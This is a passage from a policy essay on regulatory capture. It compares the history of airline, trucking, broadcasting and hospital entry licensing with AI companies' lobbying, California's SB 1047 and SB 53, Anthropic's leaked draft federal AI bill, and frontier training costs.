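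The CAB had no authority over flights within a single state, so economists could compare fares on those flights with fares on the routes it regulated. In California, state officials had no control over entry until 1965. That year Michael Levine reported in the *Yale Law Journal* that the cheapest ticket from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost less than half as much as the cheapest from Boston to Washington, a flight only about 60 miles longer. William Jordan studied the California airlines in more detail and concluded in 1970 that fares on the CAB's routes would have been 32% to 47% lower without its regulation. A Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy published similar comparisons in the mid-1970s.

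| Route | Who controlled entry | Miles | Fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles–San Francisco | California | 338 | $18.75 |
| Chicago–Minneapolis | CAB | 339 | $38.89 |
| New York–Pittsburgh | CAB | 335 | $37.96 |
| Dallas–Houston | Texas | 239 | $13.89 to $23.15 |
| Las Vegas–Los Angeles | CAB | 236 | $28.70 |

The airlines replied that California had good weather and unusually heavy traffic. Those conditions probably explain some of the gap, but the Texas fares suggest that they don't explain all of it. The Texas route had entry barriers too. Southwest Airlines won state approval in 1968, but three existing airlines sued and kept it from flying until 1971.

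High fares did not make the CAB's airlines especially profitable. They couldn't compete on price, so they offered more flights and better meals, and by the early 1970s their planes were flying about half empty. Suppose a flight on a 100-seat plane costs $2,000 to operate. The airline breaks even at $40 a ticket with 50 passengers, but at $25 with 80. Much of the extra money passengers paid therefore covered the cost of empty seats instead of adding to the airlines' profits.

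The CAB began to relax its rules in the mid-1970s, particularly after the economist Alfred Kahn became chairman in 1977. President Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act on 24 October 1978 (Keller, *40 Years of Airline Deregulation*, 2018), and the CAB closed at the end of 1984. In 1982, Thomas Gale Moore, an economist at the Hoover Institution, wrote in *Deregulation and Re-Regulation of Transportation* that fares were "down sharply". But fares had been falling for years as jets improved, so a before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of deregulation. Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston tried to allow for this in 1995 and estimated that fares were 22% lower than they would have been under continued regulation. This is a large gain for passengers, but well below Jordan's range.

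Deregulation opened the US airline market to newcomers in 1978, but it did not produce many lasting competitors. Dozens of airlines started up, most of them failed or merged, and four companies now carry most domestic passengers.

### Trucking

Before 1935 almost anyone with a truck could haul freight between states. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) described thousands of small operators in the 1920s and early 1930s, many of them poorly trained and short of money, who often did not know their own costs. Congress rejected 37 bills to regulate them before the Depression led it to pass one. Safety was part of the problem, but according to Moore the strongest pressure for controls came from state regulators, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) and the railways, which were losing their most profitable freight to trucks.

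The Motor Carrier Act of 1935 grandfathered existing truckers only if they could document their earlier service, and the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) was strict about the proof, according to Econlib. Newcomers needed a certificate of public convenience and necessity. Certificates usually specified which goods a company could carry and between which places, so a truck might have to return empty after delivering a full load. Requests for new or wider certificates became by far the largest group of formal cases before the ICC, according to Chandler's *Convenience and Necessity* (1967).

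Truckers could sell their certificates, known as operating rights. Moore estimated that all the operating rights in the industry were worth between $2 billion and $3 billion in 1972. An article from the Cato Institute explains that these prices suggested above-normal profits, since nobody would pay for the right to run a trucking business that earned only a normal return. At a 10% return, for example, a company would pay $1 million for a certificate only if it expected to earn an extra $100,000 a year from it.

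The ICC answered that operating rights could not push up rates, because it didn't count their value among the assets on which truckers were entitled to a return. This gets the causation backwards, since critics were arguing that high rates made the rights valuable. Kamerschen and Paul (1978) raised a more serious challenge in *The Value of Operating Rights in Regulated Trucking*. They disputed that the prices proved monopoly, since a buyer might also be paying for the seller's customers or reputation. But a failing carrier's reputation can't have been worth much, and Reason's *Regulation of the Truckers, by the Truckers, for the Truckers* quotes the industry's own lobby acknowledging that even carriers close to bankruptcy could sell their rights for far more than the cost on their books.

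In the 1950s, court rulings exempted processed poultry from regulation by the Interstate Commerce Commission, and the Department of Agriculture found that trucking rates for fresh poultry fell by about a third.

The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 kept the certificate requirement but shifted much of the burden of proof to objectors. An applicant had to show that it was fit to operate and that its service would meet some public demand. Objectors then had to show that licensing it would be against the public interest. The number of licensed carriers more than doubled over the next ten years. Rates for full truckloads fell by about a quarter, after inflation, between 1977 and 1982, partly because of the recession. Operating rights lost nearly all their value, and in December 1980 American accounting rules required companies to write off whatever they had paid for them. Moore writes that by the mid-1990s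 virtually all controls on trucking had gone, except those on household goods.

Unionised drivers gained more from trucking regulation than truck owners did. Nancy Rose found in 1987 that these drivers had earned about 50% more than non-union drivers under regulation, and that the premium fell below 30% after the reform. She estimated that they had captured roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the industry's extra income from regulation. Recent buyers who had paid full price for operating rights were earning only a normal return, because the sellers had already taken the gain, yet these buyers had the most to lose when Congress removed the barrier to entry.

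### Broadcasting

Broadcasters faced a similar test of "public interest, convenience, or necessity" from 1927. In broadcasting there was a physical reason to limit entry, because two stations on the same frequency in one city interfere with each other. Licences were free, so when several applicants wanted the same channel, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to choose. After a 1945 Supreme Court ruling, it did so in comparative hearings, where applicants argued over who would serve the public best.

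The FCC considered factors such as whether the owners had other stations, whether they would help run this one, and what programmes they promised. These factors could not be measured on a common scale, and hearings could last for years. An applicant who could influence a commissioner stood to gain a fortune. In 1958 Richard Mack resigned from the FCC after evidence emerged that he had taken money from a lawyer working for an applicant for a Miami television channel. The applicant had won the channel, and was a subsidiary of National Airlines, one of the 16 grandfathered airlines.

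Existing stations could also challenge a new licence on the grounds that it would hurt them financially, and from 1958 the FCC had to consider arguments that the public would get worse service as a result. Cable companies, which could bring in stations from distant cities, were a greater threat. From 1966 the FCC required a cable company in any of the 100 largest markets to prove at a hearing that bringing in distant stations would serve the public interest. Later rules restricted the films and sports that pay channels could show.

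The FCC argued that these limits served the public interest because cable might ruin local stations that people watched for free. But the number of local stations kept rising after the courts and the FCC removed most of the limits between 1977 and 1980. Cable grew from about 16 million households in 1980 to more than 50 million in 1990. The FCC's fear seems to have been exaggerated, although broadcasters eventually lost much of their audience.

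The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that the government should sell the right to use a frequency, as it would sell land. Frequencies were scarce, he pointed out, but so are most things, including land, which is sold without hearings to decide who deserves it. When he put the idea to the FCC that year, a commissioner asked him if it was a joke. Thomas Hazlett later argued that the licensing system was never simply a response to interference. Courts had begun to protect established stations from interference in 1926, but big broadcasters and politicians preferred licences, which kept out competitors and gave officials influence over what went on air.

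In the 1980s, with Congress's approval, the FCC awarded many mobile phone licences by lottery. The lotteries attracted hundreds of thousands of applications, many from people who did not intend to run a phone network. One group won the licence for Cape Cod in 1989 and sold it to a telephone company for $41 million. Congress authorised auctions in 1993, and they have since raised more than $200 billion.

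An auction gives the public most of the value of a scarce licence and leaves less room for favouritism, but it doesn't help poorer firms. In 1996 the FCC reserved some mobile licences for small companies and let them pay in instalments, but the largest winner, NextWave, promised $4.7 billion and then went bankrupt. Congress extended auctions to new commercial broadcasting stations in 1997. Existing stations kept their licences without bidding, and each borrowed a free second channel to use during the switch to digital television.

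### Hospitals

Most American states require a certificate of need before anyone can open certain health facilities or add beds or expensive equipment. New York introduced the requirement for hospitals in 1964. Congress pressed the other states to follow in the 1970s because insurers then paid hospitals whatever their treatment cost, which encouraged hospitals to build too much and fill the beds. Congress dropped this policy in 1986, after the payment system had started to change, but most states kept their laws.

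*What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) describes how to apply for a certificate of need. In Connecticut, an applicant must publish a notice in a newspaper at least 20 days before applying. Officials have 30 days to decide if the application is complete and, once it is, usually 90 days to review it. If three people ask for a public hearing, the state must hold one, which lengthens the process. Connecticut charges $500 regardless of the project's size, though it may now also bill for outside experts. Massachusetts charges 0.2% of the project's value, or $2 million for a billion-dollar hospital.

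Of the 38 states examined, only six bar competitors and others from intervening in applications. Critics call this power to intervene the competitor's veto. Among applications that received a full review in Kentucky between 2019 and 2023, officials rejected 16% of the unopposed ones and 57% of the opposed ones. Decisions took an average of 5.4 months without opposition and 10.2 months with it. Hospitals presumably oppose the applications that threaten them most, and perhaps those that look weakest, so their objections may not have caused all of the difference.

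Rejection rates also leave out applicants who give up. West Virginia rejected only 4% of applications over several years, but another 17% were withdrawn because of competitors' opposition. *Certificate of Need* (Slivinski and Mitchell, 2026), a briefing from the libertarian Cato Institute, describes incumbents who drop an objection once the applicant agrees to stay out of their territory. Without the state's involvement, such a deal between private companies would normally break antitrust law.

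Certificate-of-need laws seem to keep competitors out. The most rigorous study that Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed covered six states that stopped requiring certificates for surgery centres, which compete with hospitals for simple and profitable operations. The number of centres per person rose by more than 40%, and by more than 90% in rural areas.

The effect on cost is less clear. Slivinski and Mitchell count 45 statistical tests of spending per service, of which 60% link the laws to higher spending and 7% to lower. Courtemanche and Garuccio, whose work the Kentucky Hospital Association funded, find that the evidence on prices is sparse and mixed, and that none of the studies can establish cause. They also find little sign that the laws make hospitals more profitable. In 2024 hospitals had an average operating margin of 5.1% in states with the laws and 5.9% in states without. This comparison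 is crude, but the Cournot model would predict the opposite. One plausible explanation is that the laws restrict incumbents too, since existing hospitals also need a certificate to add beds. Hospitals also can't raise prices freely, because the government sets many of them and insurers negotiate the rest.

Some findings on quality favour the laws. A surgical team that does more operations may get better at them, so concentrating heart surgery in fewer hospitals could save lives. In *Certificate of need laws*, Conover and Bailey (2020) reviewed 90 articles and estimated that the laws prevented about one death per 1,000 heart bypass patients. Among elderly patients, they estimated about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 in states with strict laws, but nearly five more in states with looser ones. Studies that followed states before and after repeal have mostly found that bypass deaths fell or did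 not rise. After Pennsylvania's repeal, operations shifted towards surgeons with lower death rates. The case for the laws in heart surgery therefore looks weaker than it once did.

The case for certificate-of-need laws is somewhat stronger for care that people can get outside hospitals. Most of the results that Courtemanche and Garuccio cite for operations such as joint replacement favour the laws, for instance by showing fewer infections, and so does the one study of hospices. The review these laws require may weed out careless newcomers, even though its official purpose is to judge need. A study of areas near state borders found that the laws reduced scans of little medical value without much effect on useful ones, which is close to what the laws were originally for.

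Conover and Bailey also added up the laws' costs and benefits. Their best estimate was that costs exceeded benefits by $302 million, or 8%, in 2008, but the plausible range ran from a net benefit of about $3.6 billion to a net cost of about $6 billion. They put the probability that benefits exceeded costs at 54%. Their best estimate was still a net cost because the largest plausible losses were much bigger than the largest plausible gains.

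Slivinski and Mitchell are far more confident. Of 448 tests, they classify 53% as unfavourable to the laws and 12% as favourable. But a tally gives a weak comparison of two groups of states the same weight as a careful study of a repeal. Their stronger evidence is that only one of 42 studies of repeal or reform found that things got worse. Their rural comparison is less convincing. They find 21.5 hospitals per 100,000 people in the most rural counties of poorer states without the laws, against 7.4 in similar states with them. The states without the laws may be more sparsely populated, and sparsely populated areas need more hospitals per person to keep them within reach.

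Hospitals warn that after repeal, surgery centres would take their profitable patients, forcing hospitals to close wards that serve the poor. Researchers have not ruled this out. The study of surgery centres found no increase in rural hospital closures, but closures are so rare that the study could have missed a doubling in their number.

As of May 2026, 35 states and Washington, D.C., had certificate-of-need programmes, according to HFMA's *States overhaul certificate-of-need laws* (2026). Slivinski and Mitchell count 39 states because they include those that require a certificate only for services such as ambulances. New Hampshire abolished its programme in 2016, and Florida and South Carolina repealed most of their requirements in 2019 and 2023 respectively. In April 2026 Tennessee's legislature voted to end the requirement for most acute care hospitals in 2030. Rhode Island kept its law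 but narrowed it, and no longer lets direct competitors oppose an application (Cavanaugh (2026), in *CON Quarterly*).

### Need tests and safety tests

The airline and trucking records suggest that licensing protects incumbents most when applicants must show that the market needs another firm, rather than that they can operate safely. This need test is meant to limit entry, so it can exclude a competent applicant who could afford to comply. A safety test would exclude that applicant only by mistake or delay.

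Airlines provide the best evidence that a demanding safety licence can coexist with a rush of new companies. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled both safety and entry until 1958 (Yesterday's Airlines' *The Regulated Era 1938-1978*), when a separate aviation agency took over safety. Deregulation removed the requirement to show that a new service was needed, but left the safety rules alone. Every airline that started after 1978 still had to satisfy the safety agency before it could carry passengers, and dozens did. The rate of fatal accidents continued to fall.

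This argument has two limits. First, the old system controlled prices as well as entry. The CAB set airfares, and Congress had exempted truckers from antitrust law so that they could set rates together, so some of the harm came from price-fixing. Second, expensive safety tests can also keep many companies out, as the effect of the 1962 drug amendments on smaller companies showed, so the cost of proving something can matter as much as what an applicant has to prove.

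None of the AI licensing proposals of 2023 would have asked whether the country needed another developer, so people who cite the CAB against them are comparing them with a different kind of licence. But a standard like the FRONTIER Act's, which weighs a model's benefits against its risks, could still introduce a need test. If a similar model is already on sale, an official might reasonably conclude that a second one adds little benefit, and the newcomer would then face a stricter standard than the incumbent did. A licensing hearing at which established developers could object to a rival's application would carry a similar danger, even if they could only raise safety concerns.

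### How the protection ended

Most of the big airlines opposed deregulation at first, with United the main exception, and the truckers' association and the Teamsters union fought it hard, but both industries were deregulated anyway. Stigler's theory doesn't easily explain why a well-organised industry would lose a rule that benefits it.

Sam Peltzman later suggested that airlines had less to lose than it appeared, because empty seats and rising costs had used up most of their gains from regulation. His explanation fits the airline record quite well, but he conceded that it doesn't explain trucking, where operating rights were still valuable when Congress destroyed their value. Trucking is therefore better evidence that a political majority can overrule an industry with a lot to lose.

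Conditions in the 1970s were unusually favourable to deregulation. Inflation made high fares and freight rates a political issue, and both Presidents Ford and Carter wanted reform. Low air fares within California and Texas gave reformers an example that voters could understand. Regulators also came to support reform. The ICC approved about 70% of trucking applications in 1976 and nearly all of them by 1979, before the law changed. Once regulators began admitting new firms, existing firms had less reason to defend the system.

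Hospitals are a less encouraging case, because most states still require certificates of need forty years after Congress stopped making them do so. Recent repeals are partly a response to federal money, since the government scores states partly on these laws when it divides a $50 billion rural health fund. HFMA says that 17 states promised changes in their applications, while CBS News' *Trump dangles rural health dollars to push states to change hospital laws* puts the number at six. The industry has also begun to split. The chief executive of HCA Healthcare, a large hospital company based in Tennessee, called for repeal, and the state's hospital association stayed neutral. The laws may hinder a large chain that wants to expand, but they still benefit a hospital that only wants to keep its local patients.

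Tennessee will replace its need test with a licence that requires hospitals to accept patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and to provide charity care. These requirements address the fear that newcomers would take only profitable patients, and they also apply to incumbents.

Capture can end, but that took 40 years in airlines and 45 in trucking, and customers at the end were still buying services recognisable from the 1930s. An AI licence that protected the first few developers for even five years could determine who leads the industry before anyone repealed it.

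## How do AI companies influence regulation, and towards what?

AI companies could capture regulation in two opposite ways. They could win strict rules that their rivals can't afford to meet, which is what critics of licensing fear. Or they could win rules so weak that the leading companies barely have to change what they do, which Moss and Carpenter call corrosive capture. Most of the evidence since 2023 is of companies pushing for weaker rules. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the main exception because it has campaigned for stricter state laws. But a federal bill it drafted in 2026 was weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act.

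### What experts and news reports suggest

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. None worked for a company that builds general-purpose AI. The experts looked at a list of ways an industry can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

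| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding researchers whose work then reaches officials |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models, or releasing only flattering ones |
| Status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives |
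| Media capture | 7 | Shaping press coverage |

AI companies can set the agenda by telling officials that regulation would make America lose its lead over China. They can also publish voluntary safety policies in the hope that legislators will use them as templates. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that technical safety measures can serve a similar purpose, because companies can point to them as a reason for lighter oversight.

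Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said AI developers had no market to protect because their products were not yet commercially successful. That was reasonable in early 2024, but OpenAI and Anthropic now earn billions of dollars a year. The other said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

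According to a former congressional staffer, large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. This is Salop and Scheffman's strategy of raising rivals' costs.

Wei and colleagues also report that many companies support regulation in public but much less so in private. A forum post, *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, gives the example of OpenAI, which lobbied the EU not to classify its GPT models as "high risk". Newer companies lobby too. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, helped found the startup Mistral and then pressed for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral.

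Interviews show what well-placed people believe, which may differ from what companies achieve. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured yet, and the United States had little AI regulation to capture at the time.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts the industry's methods into 27 mechanisms, from lobbying to hype, and looks for them in 100 news articles. It finds 249 instances, spread across 89 of the articles. It also lists 11 recurring arguments, of which the most common are that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape. None of the 11 is an argument for stricter rules.

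These totals are weak evidence of how common capture is. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles because they were about capture. The other 75 came from Reuters, from periods around three AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, so the result depends heavily on which articles are included. Two people read each article separately. Before discussing their answers, they had picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35.

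The definition of a mechanism is also broad, since it includes ignoring copyright law and exaggerating what a product can do. A company that breaks the law has not necessarily captured the regulator. The list of mechanisms has no separate entry for lobbying for strict rules to exclude rivals, so the study was not well designed to detect that. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure the extent of capture or its causes.

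Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested the narrower worry that companies overwhelm officials with technical information. They examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal consultations and proposed rules about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This fits the earlier interviews, in which only one expert mentioned information overload. But public comments are the most visible channel, and a company with something to hide would presumably prefer to meet officials privately.

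The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in *AI & Society* in 2025 that AI safety rules will be especially prone to capture. Dickinson cites his three reasons: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, Metcalf worries that powerful incumbents will exploit safety rules for economic or political advantage.

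He gives good reasons to expect companies to influence regulation, but those reasons don't show in which direction. A company that knows more than the regulator can exaggerate a danger to justify an expensive test, or hide a danger to avoid such a test. Concentrated resources also matter less when the companies that have them spend against each other, as AI companies have done since 2024.

### California's two safety bills

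The first big fight was over SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The bill did not require a licence. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator. Its supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company.

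Anthropic first asked legislators to drop a proposed new state agency from the bill and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted many of its amendments, and in August 2024 it told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. According to *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案*, published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2026 that he had written several alternative structures for the bill, drafted most of the letter proposing amendments and telephoned the governor. He reasoned that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral.

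Newsom vetoed the bill anyway in September 2024. One of his objections was to the threshold meant to protect startups. It limited the bill to the largest and most expensive models, and he argued that smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a much milder bill also written by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require outside audits. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European rules as complying with California's. Several technology trade groups opposed the bill.

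When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other leading developers already followed. This resembles what the former staffer described and the experts' fear that voluntary policies would become the template for law. Such a rule costs Anthropic very little. However, SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they could raise costs only for rivals like Meta and xAI, which can easily afford a safety framework.

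The big companies' opposition to SB 1047 shows only that they did not want costly rules for themselves, not that they oppose entry barriers. The bill exempted nearly everyone else, so it would hardly have hindered newcomers, and a wish to keep out competitors would have been no reason to support it. A better test would be a bill that imposed the same expensive duties on small developers, but there have been few of those since the Blumenthal-Hawley outline of 2023.

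### Spending, and the accusation against Anthropic

According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and Anthropic reported $720,000. In 2025 each spent roughly $3 million, and Meta spent about $26 million, though much of Meta's spending was on issues other than AI.

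Campaign spending is larger, and its purpose is clearer. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025. It planned to spend $125 million in 2026 on candidates who want lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's frontier AI law in the state assembly. Anthropic gave $20 million, about a sixth of Leading the Future's planned spending, to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour safety rules.

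In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups. Amodei replied a week later, pointing out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He also said that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic because so many of them were its customers.

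The first half of this reply is strong. The second is weaker, because the startups that buy access to Claude are mostly not the ones that might build a competitor. But Sacks offered no document or testimony about Anthropic's motives. He also had a stake in the argument as a technology investor, and Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* later reported that he favoured little or no regulation. Wei and colleagues had already warned that companies sometimes make self-serving accusations of capture, and the same caution seems sensible for investors.

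Sacks's claim about Anthropic's influence looks more plausible now than when he made it. In his December 2026 post, Amodei said that after SB 53 Anthropic had pushed for stronger laws in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that he believed it had played a key role in passing the country's strongest state law, in Illinois (凤凰网). Anthropic's head of state policy told *WIRED* that transparency and self-reporting were no longer enough for the most powerful systems, according to a summary on Fast Feed. This evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic wants these laws for safety, commercial advantage or both.

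### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework for federal law, asking Congress to require independent testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also asked governments and industry to set standards for the evaluators. Anthropic urged Congress not to override state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law to replace them, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

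On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The 37-page text was unfinished, with an empty findings section and three possible titles. It never names the company (Rijo, 2026, in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*), but a spokesperson confirmed that it was Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic's framework (June) | Leaked draft (October) | FRONTIER Act |
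|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Outside evaluators | Governments and industry set standards | Register and certify themselves | Need a government licence |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Government has authority to block or delay | Commerce Department must persuade a federal court | Secretary of Commerce can issue an order |

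The draft would require a large developer to hire outside evaluators to assess its models every 180 days. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. If the evaluators found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists, they would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

The evaluators would need no licence, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price" (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). This could happen even though payment couldn't depend on the result, because a developer unhappy with a strict evaluator could hire a different one next time. Without a licence or official standards to meet, new evaluators could also enter the market more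 easily than under the FRONTIER Act, and cheap audits would help small developers compete with incumbents.

To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to show a court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The court could then suspend the model for an initial 45 days. It would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

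Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. A judge might well consider it anyway, since the case would be about that harm. The requirement to go to court first seems more important. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue the order without a judge's permission, which could matter a great deal if a model were already helping people attack hospitals or power stations.

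Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override state laws on safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, although states could still regulate matters such as child safety. But it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, argued that a law that overrides state laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time.

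Hashim calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act but says it has better provisions on company security, models that escape containment and AI that does AI research. The draft's compute threshold is also ten times lower, so more developers would count as frontier developers. The lower threshold is the only feature that could burden smaller companies, but the safety plans, outside evaluations and incident reports were aimed at the biggest developers.

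### The company's response

Anthropic's explanation of the bill changed within days. In October its spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in its June framework and that Congress should act on these "sensible policies" (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, then called the text a translation of the framework for a few offices, and promised to rewrite the part on state laws because it was "not precise enough". He said the risk thresholds came from California law but probably needed another look, and that the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse.

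Cimino compared the court procedure to how the government handles urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that workplace law lets a court order a temporary halt before the employer has notice, and that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. Cimino also said that the draft left the government's national security powers in place. This appears to conflict with Stanciuc's report that the draft would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model, unless the text contains an exception.

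On 7 December Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone beyond its task and that he had not read the document (EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026). He took responsibility for the mistakes and said that the document was not even a first draft of a full bill. That may well be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement that Congress should act on the policies in the document. Whether Amodei had read it also matters less than he implies, because a congressional office that asks a company for legal language may use it either way.

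### Is any of this capture?

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture starts with a definition of the public interest. Anthropic's own framework is a useful definition for judging the leaked draft, because the company can hardly dispute it. In the framework, Anthropic asked for standards for evaluators and power to block dangerous models. The draft left out the standards and made the blocking power hard to use. It therefore moved away from what Anthropic had said the country needed, in a direction that would reduce the burden on large developers.

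The test also requires intent and effect. The draft has had no effect so far, since nobody has introduced it in Congress and no law has changed because of it. The intent is unclear. Hashim thinks Anthropic was protecting itself from a hostile government, which is plausible because the company was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time. A company that fears political punishment would want a judge to check the Commerce Department's power over it, even if it didn't want to avoid safety rules. That would still be self-interest, but protection against abuse of power can also serve the public.

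The history of SB 1047 comes closer to showing that AI companies affect legislation. Anthropic asked for a weaker bill, and legislators then weakened it. Amodei says he wanted to save the bill from a veto, and nobody has produced evidence to the contrary. The other large developers wanted the bill to fail, and Newsom vetoed it, but many startups and academics also opposed it, and Newsom gave his own reasons. To show that the companies caused the veto, a critic would need to know what Newsom would have done without their opposition.

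The theory that Anthropic wants strict laws to keep out competitors is also unproven. Its influence on regulation is fairly well documented, partly by Amodei himself, but the laws it has supported exempt small companies. An internal memo comparing a rule's cost to Anthropic with its cost to rivals might show intent, and a startup that gave up training a model because of SB 53 or the Illinois law might show effect, but neither has come to light.

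Companies can also influence regulation by preventing a law, which is harder to trace. Three senators from both parties were close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to anonymous sources cited by the newsletter Punchbowl (Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill*, 2026). If this is right, a single company delayed federal legislation. But it's unclear from the headline whether Anthropic thought the bill too strict or too weak, so the episode could support either theory of capture or neither.

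## Would a licence add much to the cost of computing power and capital?

One expert told Wei and colleagues that regulatory barriers hardly matter beside a billion-dollar training run. That is roughly right for companies already at the frontier, which would barely notice the paperwork. The argument is weaker for a developer that has raised a billion or two and is about to cross a licensing threshold, because a long wait or a real chance of refusal could cost it much more than the paperwork.

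### What frontier developers spend

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses data from the research institute Epoch AI to track the record cost of a training run. The record rose from under $1 million a decade ago to hundreds of millions by July 2026, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. It has therefore roughly doubled each year. That is at the low end of the growth reported in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), which covered the eight years before the study. They expected the largest models to cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

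These figures cover only the final run, which produces the model a company releases. Before that, developers pay for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the split for OpenAI and for two Chinese companies that disclosed their accounts when they went public.

| Developer | Period | Computing for R&D | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
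|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

The shares have wide margins of error, but in all three cases the final runs were the smaller part of the bill.

The leaders have since greatly increased their spending. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts described in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). About $19 billion of that went on research and development, the Chinese news agency 财联社 reported in *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026). Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's account of Anthropic's stock market filing. In all of 2023, it spent $433 million, according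 to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

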